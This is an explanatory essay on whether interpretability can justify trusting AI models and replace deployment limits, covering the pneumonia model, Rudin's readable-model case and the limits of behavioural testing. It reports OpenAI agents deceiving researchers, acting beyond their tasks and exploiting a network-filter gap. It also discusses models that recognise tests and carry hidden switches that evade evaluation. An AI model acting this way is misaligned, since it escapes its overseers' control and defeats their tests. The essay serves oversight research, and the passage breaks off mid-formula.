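# Interpretability as a Condition for Trusting AI, and Whether It Can Replace Limits on Deployment

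## Black boxes, interpretability and deployment limits

Interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of an AI model produce its outputs. A deployment limit restricts who may use a model, for what, with what permissions, at what scale or from what date. Both are responses to the fact that the companies building the most capable AI systems cannot explain in detail how those systems work. Developers can use either approach or both, but it is an open question how much a better understanding of a system would justify loosening the limits on it.

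The systems at issue are mostly large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Many of these models now also work as agents that run code, browse websites and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

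### Why a readable network is still a black box

A network's parameters are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and a large model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they can differ from one input to the next. For example, a unit with two inputs and the parameters 0.5 and −2 computes 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 1 = 1 when its inputs are 6 and 1. When its inputs are 2 and 3, it computes −5, but a common rule turns negative results into zero, so the activation is 0.

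Modern language models chain an enormous number of such steps together in a design called the transformer. Each word or word-piece in the text has its own list of activations, and every layer of the network adds something to that list. Leaving out a rescaling step, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update at each layer as

new list = old list + A(old list) + M(old list + A(old list)).

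Here A, the attention step, moves information between positions in the text, and M transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into its prediction.

An engineer with access to the model can print every one of these numbers but has no account of what they do, because no person decided it. In ordinary software, a programmer decides what the program does. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function there. A network instead gets its parameters from training. The training program shows the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this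 over a vast body of data. The developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Amodei borrows a comparison from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who likes to say that such systems are grown more than built, much as a gardener supplies the water and the trellis but does not design the plant's exact shape.

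Training can produce a surprising mechanism even in simple cases. Suppose that basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of training photographs. An image classifier might then learn to label anything orange a basketball, and it would score well on new photographs from the same collection. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses this case to show how a model can be accurate without learning the distinction that matters. Nobody wrote the orange rule, and it would not be written out anywhere in the parameters. Examining the network one unit at a time doesn't help much either. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers looked at individual units in language models, a few had an obvious meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of different words and concepts.

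People also use "black box" to mean that someone lacks access to a model. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only the text going in and coming out, because the company keeps the rest private. The company could easily release the parameters, but outsiders would then have the same numbers as its engineers and the same lack of explanation. Access still matters a great deal for checking a model independently, since studying the internals requires reading and altering activations. Without access, outsiders are limited to behavioural testing, or judging a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs.

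### Four things called transparency

Calls for transparency in AI can refer to at least four things, and a company can supply any one of them without the others.

Disclosure is information about the developer's conduct, such as what it tested, what risks it found and what safeguards it promises. Developers usually provide it in a published safety policy or a system card, a report released with a model on its abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from the models covered by Californian and EU law. Amodei wants governments to require such disclosure, including an account of how companies use interpretability to test models before release. But a company can publish everything it knows about a model and still not know why the model behaves as it does.

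Explanations of single decisions are useful to the people those decisions affect. A rejected loan applicant may want to contest a mistaken premise or make a stronger application next time. Many of the standard tools score each part of the input by its influence on the output. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels that most affected an image classifier's classification. These scores show which inputs mattered, but not how the model used them. They can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues point out that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a serious fault in a tool for explaining the model. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is another kind of explanation. OpenAI monitors this text for clues to a model's goals, but Fortune's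 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that research by Anthropic and others has found that the text does not always reflect those goals accurately.

Some developers avoid black boxes by building models that people can read from the start. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, reserve the term "interpretable AI" for these models and give the decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, as their example. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which combines factors such as debt ratio and number of late payments into a weighted sum, and it cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. But even these simple types of model can be hard to follow. On the strictest standard in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a person should be able to work through every step from input to prediction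 in a reasonable time, and a deep enough decision tree does worse on that test than a compact neural network. Making a model readable can also reduce its accuracy. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that must base its predictions on a list of concepts people chose in advance, and it is often less accurate when the list leaves out something important. Later versions recover the accuracy by letting through extra information, which people may not be able to read.

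The leading language models are not readable in this way, so researchers must study their internals after training and try to recover the mechanism. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Barez and colleagues reserve the label for work that engages with the model's internals and supports claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. For example, if a pattern in the activations appears whenever the text is in French, this shows only that the information is present. If the model stops replying in French once a researcher erases the pattern, that is evidence that the model uses it. Most of what follows concerns this kind of interpretability, whose tools range from small detectors to maps of whole computations.

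### Kinds of deployment limit

Most kinds of limit had a prominent example in 2026. The simplest is to withhold a model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called this a delay, but Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal account that OpenAI had cancelled the launch after the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI later released a successor, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

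Developers can stage access to a model by opening it to some users before others, or vet access by limiting it to approved users. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to select partners first. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a prominent example.

Restricting a model's permissions limits what it can reach without shutting it down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened controls on the environments where it trains and tests its models, after a July 2026 security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Code that a model writes must now run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The company also separated riskier work from the internet and reduced standing privileges,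 the permissions a program holds even when it doesn't need them. These restrictions applied inside the company, to models that the public could not yet use.

Rules can also block a particular use of AI, even if they never mention AI. Amodei's example is mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions and so excludes models that nobody can explain, however accurate they are. Interpretability could lift this limit more directly than any other, because the lack of an explanation is the only obstacle. However, a lender owes the applicant reasons for one decision and may not need a full account of the model's mechanism to give them.

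Withdrawal removes a model that people are already using. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to pull Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. A company that has published a model's parameters for download cannot recall the copies.

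Pausing development goes further than any of these. A deployment limit restricts how an existing model interacts with the world, while a pause stops or slows development of the next model. OpenAI paused twice in three months. In its August statement, it reported a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations. It paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. Even a pause that is severe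 for the developer can go unnoticed by customers. The public kept using ChatGPT as before throughout the September pause. The Beijing business daily 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that the pause covered only the company's internal development.

The case for limits on development as well as release is that a model can do damage before anyone releases it. During a test on 20 September, an OpenAI agent with an information-gathering task failed to reach a search engine directly, then exploited a gap in the network filter to contact an outside chatbot. Restrictions on customers would not have prevented this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy that the company was rewriting as of August 2026, bases its requirements on a model's capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold may not be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.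 At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

### Error, misalignment and misuse

Which limit makes sense depends on what might go wrong. One risk is error, where the model fails at the task it is meant to do. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. This was probably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. The prediction fitted the records, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care might have given asthmatic patients less of the treatment that had been saving them.

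Misalignment is a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend. In one incident Condon describes, OpenAI agents gathered freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and then posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior alone whether it had its own aim or misread its task, which is one reason people want to examine models' internal workings.

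Misuse is harm that a person does with a model that works as designed. For example, someone who wants to build a biological weapon might "jailbreak" a chatbot (trick it past its safeguards) and get help that the developer meant it to refuse.

These risks call for different remedies. Vetting customers helps a good deal against misuse but does very little about a misaligned agent used by an honest customer. Cutting an agent off from the internet contains some misaligned behaviour, but it does not stop a doctor from following a bad prediction. Inspecting a model also helps more with some risks than others. It might expose the asthma rule or an unintended goal. With misuse, the bad intention is the user's, so inspection could reveal at most what dangerous knowledge the model holds and how its safeguards might fail. Amodei thinks even this would be valuable, and that looking inside models might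 let developers block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one by one.

Companies already combine interpretability with limits on deployment. The safeguards that OpenAI described in August 2026 include detectors that read a model's activations at every token it generates, alongside sandboxes and network barriers. Whether the detectors could ever make those barriers unnecessary depends on whether trusting a model requires understanding how it works, and whether that understanding, if researchers achieved it, could replace limits on deployment. Trust here means relying on a model with good evidence that it will do what people rely on it to do.

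## What can justify trust in a system nobody fully understands

People rely every day on things they do not understand, often with good reason. Whether they have good reason to rely on a particular AI model depends on the evidence they have about it and whether that evidence still applies when conditions change.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is behavior, such as acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, while trust is an attitude, which researchers often define as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt. An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both how often participants used an AI system's predictions and how willing they felt to rely on it. Reliance and trust can differ, as when a bank clerk uses a credit score because the employer requires it, even though the clerk thinks it is worthless.

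A system is trustworthy if it will do what people rely on it to do. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes two accidents in which people misjudged this. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 trusted the autopilot too much and kept relying on it after an altimeter failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia trusted the computer too little, departed from its route and hit a reef. Shen therefore wants developers to aim for trust that matches a system's real abilities, rather than as much trust as possible.

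Trust in a trustworthy system can still be a matter of luck. Suppose two hospitals buy the same accurate program for reading scans. One has compared the program's readings with the later diagnoses of its own patients, while the other relied on the sales presentation. Both trust a trustworthy system, but only the first hospital's trust is warranted, because it has good evidence. Warranted trust can also turn out badly. A patient has good reason to trust a pacemaker from a line with an excellent record, but it may still fail.

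Trust also has to be for something in particular, which Shen calls the contract. A model might deserve trust to summarise news articles but not to decide who gets a hospital bed.

### Four grounds for warranted trust

The most familiar ground is a track record. Heart patients often check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, then gradually stop. Evidence of this kind can be quite precise. If a model completes *n* independent trials without failing, an observer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean trials suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000. But this assumes that future cases resemble the trials. If 5% of future cases are of a kind that never came up, the overall failure rate is

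0.95 × (rate on familiar cases) + 0.05 × (rate on new cases),

and the trials put no ceiling on the last term. A model that fails on every new case has an overall failure rate of at least 5%, fifty times what the trials seemed to allow.

Understanding how a system works can help people predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried. Engineers can calculate whether a new bridge will carry its load before anyone drives over it, because they know how its materials respond to stress. This is the main attraction of interpretability as a basis for trust. But an incomplete or mistaken account of the mechanism can lead people to make confident predictions that are wrong.

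External constraints limit the damage when a system fails, whatever the reason. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors led to radiation overdoses. The machine had no redundant safety mechanism to prevent a software failure from becoming a catastrophe. An independent cut-off could have given patients reason to trust the treatment even if nobody trusted the software. But trusting a constraint also requires evidence that it works. The OpenAI agent, for example, got through a gap in a network filter.

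Accountability gives someone a reason to prevent failures and a duty to put them right. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) goes further, treating trust in AI as a moral relationship with the people and institutions behind it. It argues that calling the technology itself trustworthy can obscure who is responsible, and that people with experience of surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that meets every formal standard. Accountability is only indirect evidence about a model, because a company that would lose a great deal from a failure has a strong incentive to look for faults but may not be able to find them. Accountability also offers little comfort when the harm is irreversible.

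### The pneumonia model as a test case

The model that rated asthma patients as being at lower risk than others came from a large American project in the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

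Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. They inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same kind of records, though nobody had found it inside a network. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive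 care, and the networks might have learned to rate pregnancy as safe.

Testing the networks on more of the hospitals' past records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same intensive care. The pattern was true under existing practice but would become dangerous once hospitals used the model to change that practice. Any theory of what justifies trust has to account for cases like this, where the past evidence is good but using the system makes the future different from the past.

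### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of understanding people now demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and why it works is still uncertain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes London describing "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions as commonplace in medicine, meaning that doctors often act on observed associations without a theory to explain them.

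London also thinks that confidence in a mechanism can hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials later showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it, but they had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

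*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument: medicine should judge machine-learning models by the same standards of evidence as its other interventions. London reads the pneumonia case as a warning against using a model for the wrong task. The networks predicted who was likely to die given the usual care, not who could safely go without it. Caruana (2022) makes a similar point about a later model with the same asthma pattern, which was good enough for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. London would limit each model to tasks for which researchers have validated it, and would require a new trial before hospitals used one to decide admissions.

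This advice is sound, but it does not settle what the pneumonia researchers should have done. They were planning such a clinical trial, and they rejected the networks because using them might have harmed patients in it. Trials need some prior assurance of safety. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that examining a model can provide some of that assurance, because developers can discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients. They agree that examination should never replace a trial, and see no reason to choose between the two.

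The analogy with drugs is also weaker than it looks. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* relays the reply that drug-trial results usually carry over to ordinary practice, while a machine-learning model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. A tablet has the same chemistry in both hospitals, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital takes its scans and fills in its records. Cinà and colleagues add that medicine requires some understanding of its more complex tools. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because they need to know how it works to control the ways it can fail.

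London's examples show that trust can be justified even when nobody can explain the mechanism. They apply best when the task is narrow and researchers can run a trial in conditions like those in which the system will be used. A general-purpose language model is a much harder case because its developer cannot list all the ways people will use it, let alone run a trial for each.

### Computational reliabilism

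Durán offers a more general theory of why understanding might be unnecessary. It builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

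Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for a person to check. Their computational reliabilism holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of evidence for that:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its makers wrote down, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
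- Robustness analysis, which checks whether substantially different models give the same result. One team compared a simulation of an epidemic in Italy that represented individual people with another that divided the population into map cells.
- The history of earlier successes and failures with the same methods.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

Durán later extended the theory to machine learning and put more weight on whether a system fits with established science. Durán's example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Durán denies that its developers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, were justified in believing that any particular person was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and a face is no basis for deciding it. Inspecting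 the network's workings would not supply the missing justification, because someone would still need outside knowledge to judge whether the facial measurements that led to the label had anything to do with crime. Durán concedes that an explanation might help a critic notice that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

Under computational reliabilism, expert knowledge counts as evidence, and in the pneumonia case any doctor on the project could have explained why asthma patients survived. But the doctor first had to learn that the model rated asthma as safe, and in practice that information came from a readable set of rules.

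Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgment. A reliabilist can explain this afterwards by saying that the new hospitals fell outside the range in which the system was reliable, but someone deciding whether to buy the system needs to know that range in advance. They can investigate it by testing the system under varied conditions or by learning what the system depends on.

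Verification is also largely unavailable for language models, because it checks a program against a specification, and nobody has written down what a language model should compute. Trust therefore depends more on validation and track record, which are least reliable when conditions change.

### Shen's ladder of model access

Shen makes the strongest claim of the three, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen bases the argument on ordered levels of access to a model.

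| Level | Access | What a person can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent | What typical inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How it performs on any task and dataset |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see inside | What it has learned and how it reaches decisions |

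For Shen, an AI system is a tool with no moral character, so trusting it is only a matter of predicting its behaviour. A contract specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. Trustworthiness on that contract is then a probability:

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour).

Someone with level 2 access can run the model on any data, which is enough to gather the evidence for evaluating trust, so level 3 is not necessary. Shen argues that reading a model without running it is rarely enough. Programmers may trust a short program after reading its code, but they test long ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in a piece of code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

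The argument is valid, but it relies heavily on the premise that one "can run the model on any data." Shen distinguishes estimation, where testers have plenty of data from the conditions of use, from inference, where they have to reason from other evidence. The pneumonia model needed inference, because no past records showed what would happen once it decided who was admitted.

Level 2 access could still have exposed the asthma problem, because a tester could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The readable rules were useful because researchers could see from them which comparison to make. Even without that hint, a tester could have checked every fact and every pair of facts. The pneumonia dataset that Caruana and colleagues used later had 46 facts about each patient, which makes 1,035 pairs. A language model's inputs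 can't be listed this way, because it accepts any text. Testers can run it as often as they like and still miss the input that matters, and a model that can detect testing may behave differently in use.

Shen concedes that looking inside a model can require less data than testing it, and can help when people cannot yet say precisely what they want from it. Inspection is especially good at finding limitations. For example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. This lets a person predict that it will miss sauce when there is no spoon and detect sauce when there is only a spoon. But even dozens of findings that a model learned sensible things would not show that it will succeed. If this is right, inspection gives better grounds for refusing trust than for granting it.

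### Why people still want readable models

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that people demand interpretability because test scores leave out something they care about. If trust meant only confidence that a model will perform well, there would be no reason to look inside a sufficiently accurate one. But a model that forecasts crime might be accurate and still lead police to send more officers to neighbourhoods that were already over-policed. Those officers would make more arrests, producing more data that seem to confirm the forecast. People may also care which cases a model gets wrong. Handing over control has little downside if the model fails only where humans fail too, but supervision is still useful if it fails on cases that humans find easy.

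Shen would answer that people should write these concerns into the contract and test for them. Lipton doubts that this is always possible. A hiring algorithm, for example, should be ethical and legal as well as good at finding productive workers, but nobody has a formula for measuring ethics. Lipton is also skeptical of readable models. In a simple linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy, so anyone who reads that weight as the vaccine's effect could get the direction of the effect wrong.

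In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models from the start for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Explaining a black box afterwards usually means building a second, simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, while one that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives wrong explanations in the other 10% of cases, and users cannot tell which those are.

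Even a model that accurately imitates another model's predictions may reach them differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that criminal history and age correlate with race in the data, so the simple model could have used race to reproduce predictions that COMPAS made without it.

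Complicated models also leave more room for ordinary mistakes. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin counts 137 factors that people enter by hand for each COMPAS survey. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a survey is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. Rudin cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score.

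The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data that come as meaningful columns, and the best evidence is a credit-scoring contest run by FICO. The data covered about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, with 23 facts about each. The task, as *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes it, was to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Rudin's team grouped the facts into ten small scores, such as one for the length of a person's credit history, and combined them:

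risk = σ(b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₀r₁₀).

Each *r* is the risk according to one small score, each *w* is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. No weight may be negative, so a higher risk on one small score can never lower the overall probability.

This model had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806, while the best black boxes reached 73% and 0.80. The gap is too small to show that the readable model is better, but Rudin only needs it to be as good. Extreme simplicity did reduce performance. IBM's winning entry checked only six conditions and had an AUC of 0.62.

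These results do not extend to large language models, which have no readable equivalent. Shen notes that transparent models have not matched the best black boxes in many other important applications. So for language models, Rudin's argument supports a limit on deployment that keeps them out of high-stakes decisions a simpler model could make equally well.

Caruana and colleagues eventually built a readable model for the pneumonia project, using data on 14,199 of the patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again, but a doctor could now see the curve and correct it. It also rated patients with a history of chest pain as lower risk, probably for the same reason.

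According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them. The researchers were right to worry about other problems, but the case also shows how much an inspection can miss. If they had fixed the asthma rule and gone ahead, they would have put other patients at risk.

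### Whether explanations help users

Explanations might also help users directly, by showing them when to overrule a model. To test this, researchers need to measure separately how often people accept the model's correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones, because overall accuracy can hide the difference.

In an invented example, a model is right 80% of the time, and users who reject its answer are right 60% of the time on their own. Without explanations, they accept 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points. The users' accuracy rises from 77.6% to 79.6%, even though the explanations have only made them more deferential. If conditions change and the model is right only 40% of the time, the same explanations reduce the users' accuracy from 56.8% to 54.8%.

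In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some participants could see how it calculated its predictions, while others used the same model without seeing its workings. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* raises a similar concern about medical staff, who may place unwarranted confidence in a model because it seems explainable.

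In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. The model's explanations made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This suggests that explanations help most when they give people something to check.

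Another study of overreliance, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), inserted plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's answers during three kinds of task. Participants also had a search engine, and the researchers measured how much the falsehoods influenced their final work. The study did not test explanations, but the same method could show whether an explanation prompts people to check an answer or just reassures them.

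These results concern how ordinary users respond to explanations. A specialist who can alter a model's activations and watch what changes is much better placed to catch a false explanation. But the results are evidence against the idea that a company can justify trust by attaching an explanation to every output.

### The comparison with people

Human decision-makers are opaque too. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out, nobody can step through the calculations in another person's brain, and the process people use to explain a decision may be separate from the one they used to make it. An intensive-care doctor may rely partly on intuition when deciding which patients to admit. If patients can reasonably trust that doctor, it is unclear why they should demand more of a machine.

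John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A manager justifies a decision by citing reasons and goals, not neurons. Zerilli and colleagues held that justifications of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form and need not describe the system's inner structure.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they discussed what this means for automated transport. For example, if a self-driving car misreads a road sign because someone has put a sticker on it, engineers trying to prevent the next crash need to know how the vision system processed the image. An explanation in terms of the car's reasons and goals will not help them.

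There are other reasons to treat doctors and AI models differently. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* observes that a patient can question a doctor and probe the parts of a decision that matter most to them. A chatbot can also answer questions, but its answers, like its written reasoning, may not reflect what produced the decision. People also have long experience of how other people fail. A doctor who handles ordinary cases well is unlikely to fail because the scanner has changed, but a model might. A model's mistakes can also affect many more people. One doctor with a mistaken belief about asthma affects one practice, but Cinà and colleagues note that a hospital AI tool can reach a large part of the population very quickly.

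A higher standard for AI than for people can be reasonable, but it doesn't have to require full understanding. Models are easier to examine than people in some respects. A hospital can give a model the same patient's case a thousand times and change one detail each time, which it could never do with a doctor. The standard also has to take account of the alternative. If doctors make more mistakes than the model on the cases it will face, waiting to use the model until someone can explain how it works will also harm patients.

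## The argument that trust should wait for a look inside

Delay has costs, but some people think the most powerful AI systems should wait for better understanding anyway, because trusting the wrong one could do far more harm. Their argument has five steps:

1. Trusting a powerful system requires knowing how it will act in situations that nobody has tested.
2. Behavioural tests cannot establish this, least of all if the system can tell a test from real use.
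3. A system's internal processes are harder to fake than its outputs.
4. Trust therefore requires evidence from inside the system.
5. High-stakes deployment should wait until that evidence is available.

The best-known source is Amodei's April 2025 essay, which is more cautious than these five steps. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected such systems to be central to the economy and national security, and to act with so much autonomy that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

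Amodei objects to total ignorance, so partial understanding might satisfy him. He says each advance in interpretability makes a model's problems easier to diagnose. His long-run aim is an "MRI for AI" that would probably detect a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct any problem they found, and scan it again. Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years.

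He also hopes interpretability will settle whether the danger is real. In early 2025 he saw no solid evidence that models deceive people or seek power in real-world conditions, only theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. He thought looking inside models was the most likely way to find a "smoking gun".

Amodei writes in a footnote that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk. He also thought it was too early for governments to require scans. The claims that trust requires internal evidence and that deployment should wait for it are therefore stronger than his.

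### Knowing how a system will act

An agent that works across the internet will constantly meet situations that nobody tested, so people who rely on it need some reason to expect it to behave well in them. They don't need to predict every action, just as people trust colleagues without knowing what they would do in every emergency. Reliabilists would accept evidence that a process usually works, even without an explanation of how it works.

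How much people need to know about a system also depends on what it can do. If a model can draft letters but not send them, its owner does not need to know which letters it would send unsupervised. The first premise is most convincing for systems with wide permissions and little supervision, like the ones Amodei had in mind. Narrower permissions reduce the number of untested situations that could end in disaster.

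Knowledge of a model can also go out of date. Barez and colleagues point out that some models keep changing after release as they learn from users, so their test results describe an earlier version. The results of an internal inspection would become outdated in the same way.

### What behavioural tests can establish

Barez and colleagues describe four limits of behavioural testing. One is that tests become less informative over time. Developers train models on much of the web, so test questions easily leak into the training data, and even a single copy of a test there can inflate a model's score. Models also reach near-perfect scores on many tests well before they have the broader ability that people care about, and after that, people can learn little from the scores about the remaining failures.

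Another limit is that a model can give right answers for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia networks did, and still score as well as a model with a sound method.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further problem because a model may pass a safety test only by adjusting its behaviour for the test. Finally, tests do not give developers fine-grained control. To remove a dangerous skill without damaging others, developers may need to find the parts of the model that produce it, which a test score does not identify.

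Some of these limits support the argument more than others. Developers can replace a leaked or worn-out test with a new one. The lack of fine-grained control makes a model harder to repair, but it doesn't make test results less reliable. The more serious problems are that a model may reach correct answers through the wrong mechanism or recognize that it is being tested, because new questions of the same kind will not expose either one.

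*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. The agent takes the safe path when guardrails are visible, as they are during testing, but takes a shortcut through the lava when they are absent. Tests that always include guardrails cannot distinguish this agent from one that always avoids lava.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes the general case. The model contains a hidden switch, *z*(*x*), which equals 1 for some inputs *x* and 0 for all others, and the model behaves like a safe one unless *z*(*x*) = 1. Suppose that inputs that turn the switch on make up a share *q* of the tests. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss them is

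(1 − *q*)^*n*.

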